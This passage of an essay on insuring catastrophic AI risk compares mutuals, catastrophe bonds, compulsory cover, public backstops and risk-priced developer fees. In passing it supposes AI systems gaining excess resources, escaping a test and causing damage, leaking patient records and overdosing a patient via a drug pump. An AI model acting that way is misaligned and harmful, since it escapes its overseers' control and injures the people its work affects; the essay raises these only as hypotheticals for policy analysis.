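Trout and colleagues call catastrophes that cost more than roughly $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them all but uninsurable by private markets. The world's reinsurers have far more capital than that, but it also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The speed of a loss matters too, because insurers could pay $60 billion more easily over ten years of lawsuits than in one month.

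Several arrangements can extend cover, and each removes a different obstacle.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it removes | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | Outside insurers know too little about the technology | The member companies |
| Catastrophe bond | Insurers have too little capital | Investors who bought the bond |
| Compulsory cover | Firms with few assets prefer not to insure | Insurers, up to the required amount |
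| The Price-Anderson Act, for nuclear accidents | Insurers cannot bear the worst case | Insurers, then the nuclear industry, then the government |
| The US terrorism programme | Insurers withdrew after a catastrophe | Insurers and taxpayers |

A mutual of leading AI developers would have a precedent in Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping US nuclear operators police themselves. Because members pay for one another's accidents, they have a reason to share safety research. A mutual would work less well for deployers that use the same model. If 300 lenders insured one another and their shared model failed, every member would need help at once.

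A catastrophe bond raises money to cover a disaster before it happens. Investors pay into a separate fund and receive yearly interest from the company seeking protection. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, linked such inventions partly to the fear that catastrophes had become uninsurable.

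AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for AI developers. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand 10% to 14% in return, so protection would cost five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350 million to $500 million. The higher figure is only 1% of $50 billion, though the paper suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

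The bonds also need a clear trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release money faster but might not match the harm. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but would weaken each company's reason to be careful.

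AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. This is Beck's inference applied to investors instead of insurers, and it has the same weakness. Investors who already own technology shares might avoid the bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably bring down those shares too. Investors may also know too little to judge the risk. Trout and colleagues note that somebody would still have to assess that risk before a company could sell the bonds.

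Compulsory cover makes judgment-proof firms pay for risks they would otherwise leave to others, but it does not ensure that insurers will sell it. If the law required the lender to hold $80 million of AI cover and insurers together offered only $75 million, the requirement would amount to a ban. Trout would limit compulsory cover to catastrophes because the market already gives firms more reason to be careful about routine losses and faulty products.

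The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a US nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers now cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In a $20 billion accident, the government would pay about $6.5 billion. Because insurers know the maximum they can lose, they can sell the first layer with confidence.

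A similar scheme for AI could help deployers indirectly. If an insurer knew that someone else would pay for a catastrophe, it might stop excluding model failures from the lender's ordinary policy.

It might also prevent a panic. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and damaged property made up only $56 billion. They blame fear for most of the rest and think the sudden loss of insurance made matters worse.

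### Do public backstops make firms careless?

A firm has less reason to prevent a disaster if taxpayers will pay for it. Trout and colleagues accept that there is evidence of this in the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy. Backstops meant to be temporary also tend to last. Congress created the terrorism programme for three years, then extended it in 2005 and 2007. Price-Anderson was originally meant to last ten years.

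Even without a formal backstop, firms may expect the government to rescue them. Radetzki and Radetzki (2000), in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, observe that governments in wealthy countries regularly end up paying the top layer of losses after industrial catastrophes, whether or not they had agreed to. A formal scheme at least lets the government charge for its promise and set safety conditions in advance.

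The charge encourages care only if it depends on the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the US government set nuclear operators' fees in proportion to each plant's maximum power. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme for AI developers that would pay for disasters private insurers could not cover. A developer would pay a fee based on risk each time it trained a model above a certain size. If the government put the cost of a disaster at $100 billion and experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee might be $10 million. A safety measure that halved the chance would cut the fee by $5 million.

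The chance would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 10% of the group will answer "1 in 1,000" but 25% do, those who gave that answer earn a reward. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when setting its fee.

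Some of the fees would pay for safety research. The government would add money to developers' own contributions under a formula that favours projects with many backers:

total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

where each *c* is one backer's contribution. A project with a single $4 million backer would get $4 million and no public money. A project with four backers who gave $1 million each would get $16 million, of which $12 million would be public.

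The scheme answers the objection about carelessness only if the experts' estimates are roughly right. The survey rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

Trout wants developers alone to be liable for these disasters, so deployers would not pay the fee directly. Developers could still pass the cost on in their prices. The scheme would not have paid the lender's borrowers, whose $100 million award is far too small to count as a disaster.

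### Losses that money cannot repair

Some experts fear AI could cause human extinction, after which nobody could pay compensation. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for such a disaster. A fee could still discourage developers from taking this risk if they had to pay it in advance.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If an AI system escaped from a test and did $1 million of damage, its developer might owe far more than that. Trout doubts that courts could judge how close such an accident came to catastrophe, and suspects that some developers would spend more on lawyers than on safety.

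Beck, following the French philosopher François Ewald, argues that when money cannot repair the damage, prevention must replace compensation. But he also warns that people who try to prevent every disaster they can imagine may become unable to tell reason from hysteria. A firm that refused to use AI because of every imaginable harm would also give up the chance to prevent the harms that AI could prevent.

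Many deployers could cause losses that money cannot repair, even though few could cause a global catastrophe. If a clinic's AI agent publishes a patient's records, the clinic can pay the patient but cannot make the records secret again. If a hospital lets an AI system control a drug pump and a patient dies of an overdose, insurance can support the family, but only a dose limit that the system could not override would have prevented the death.
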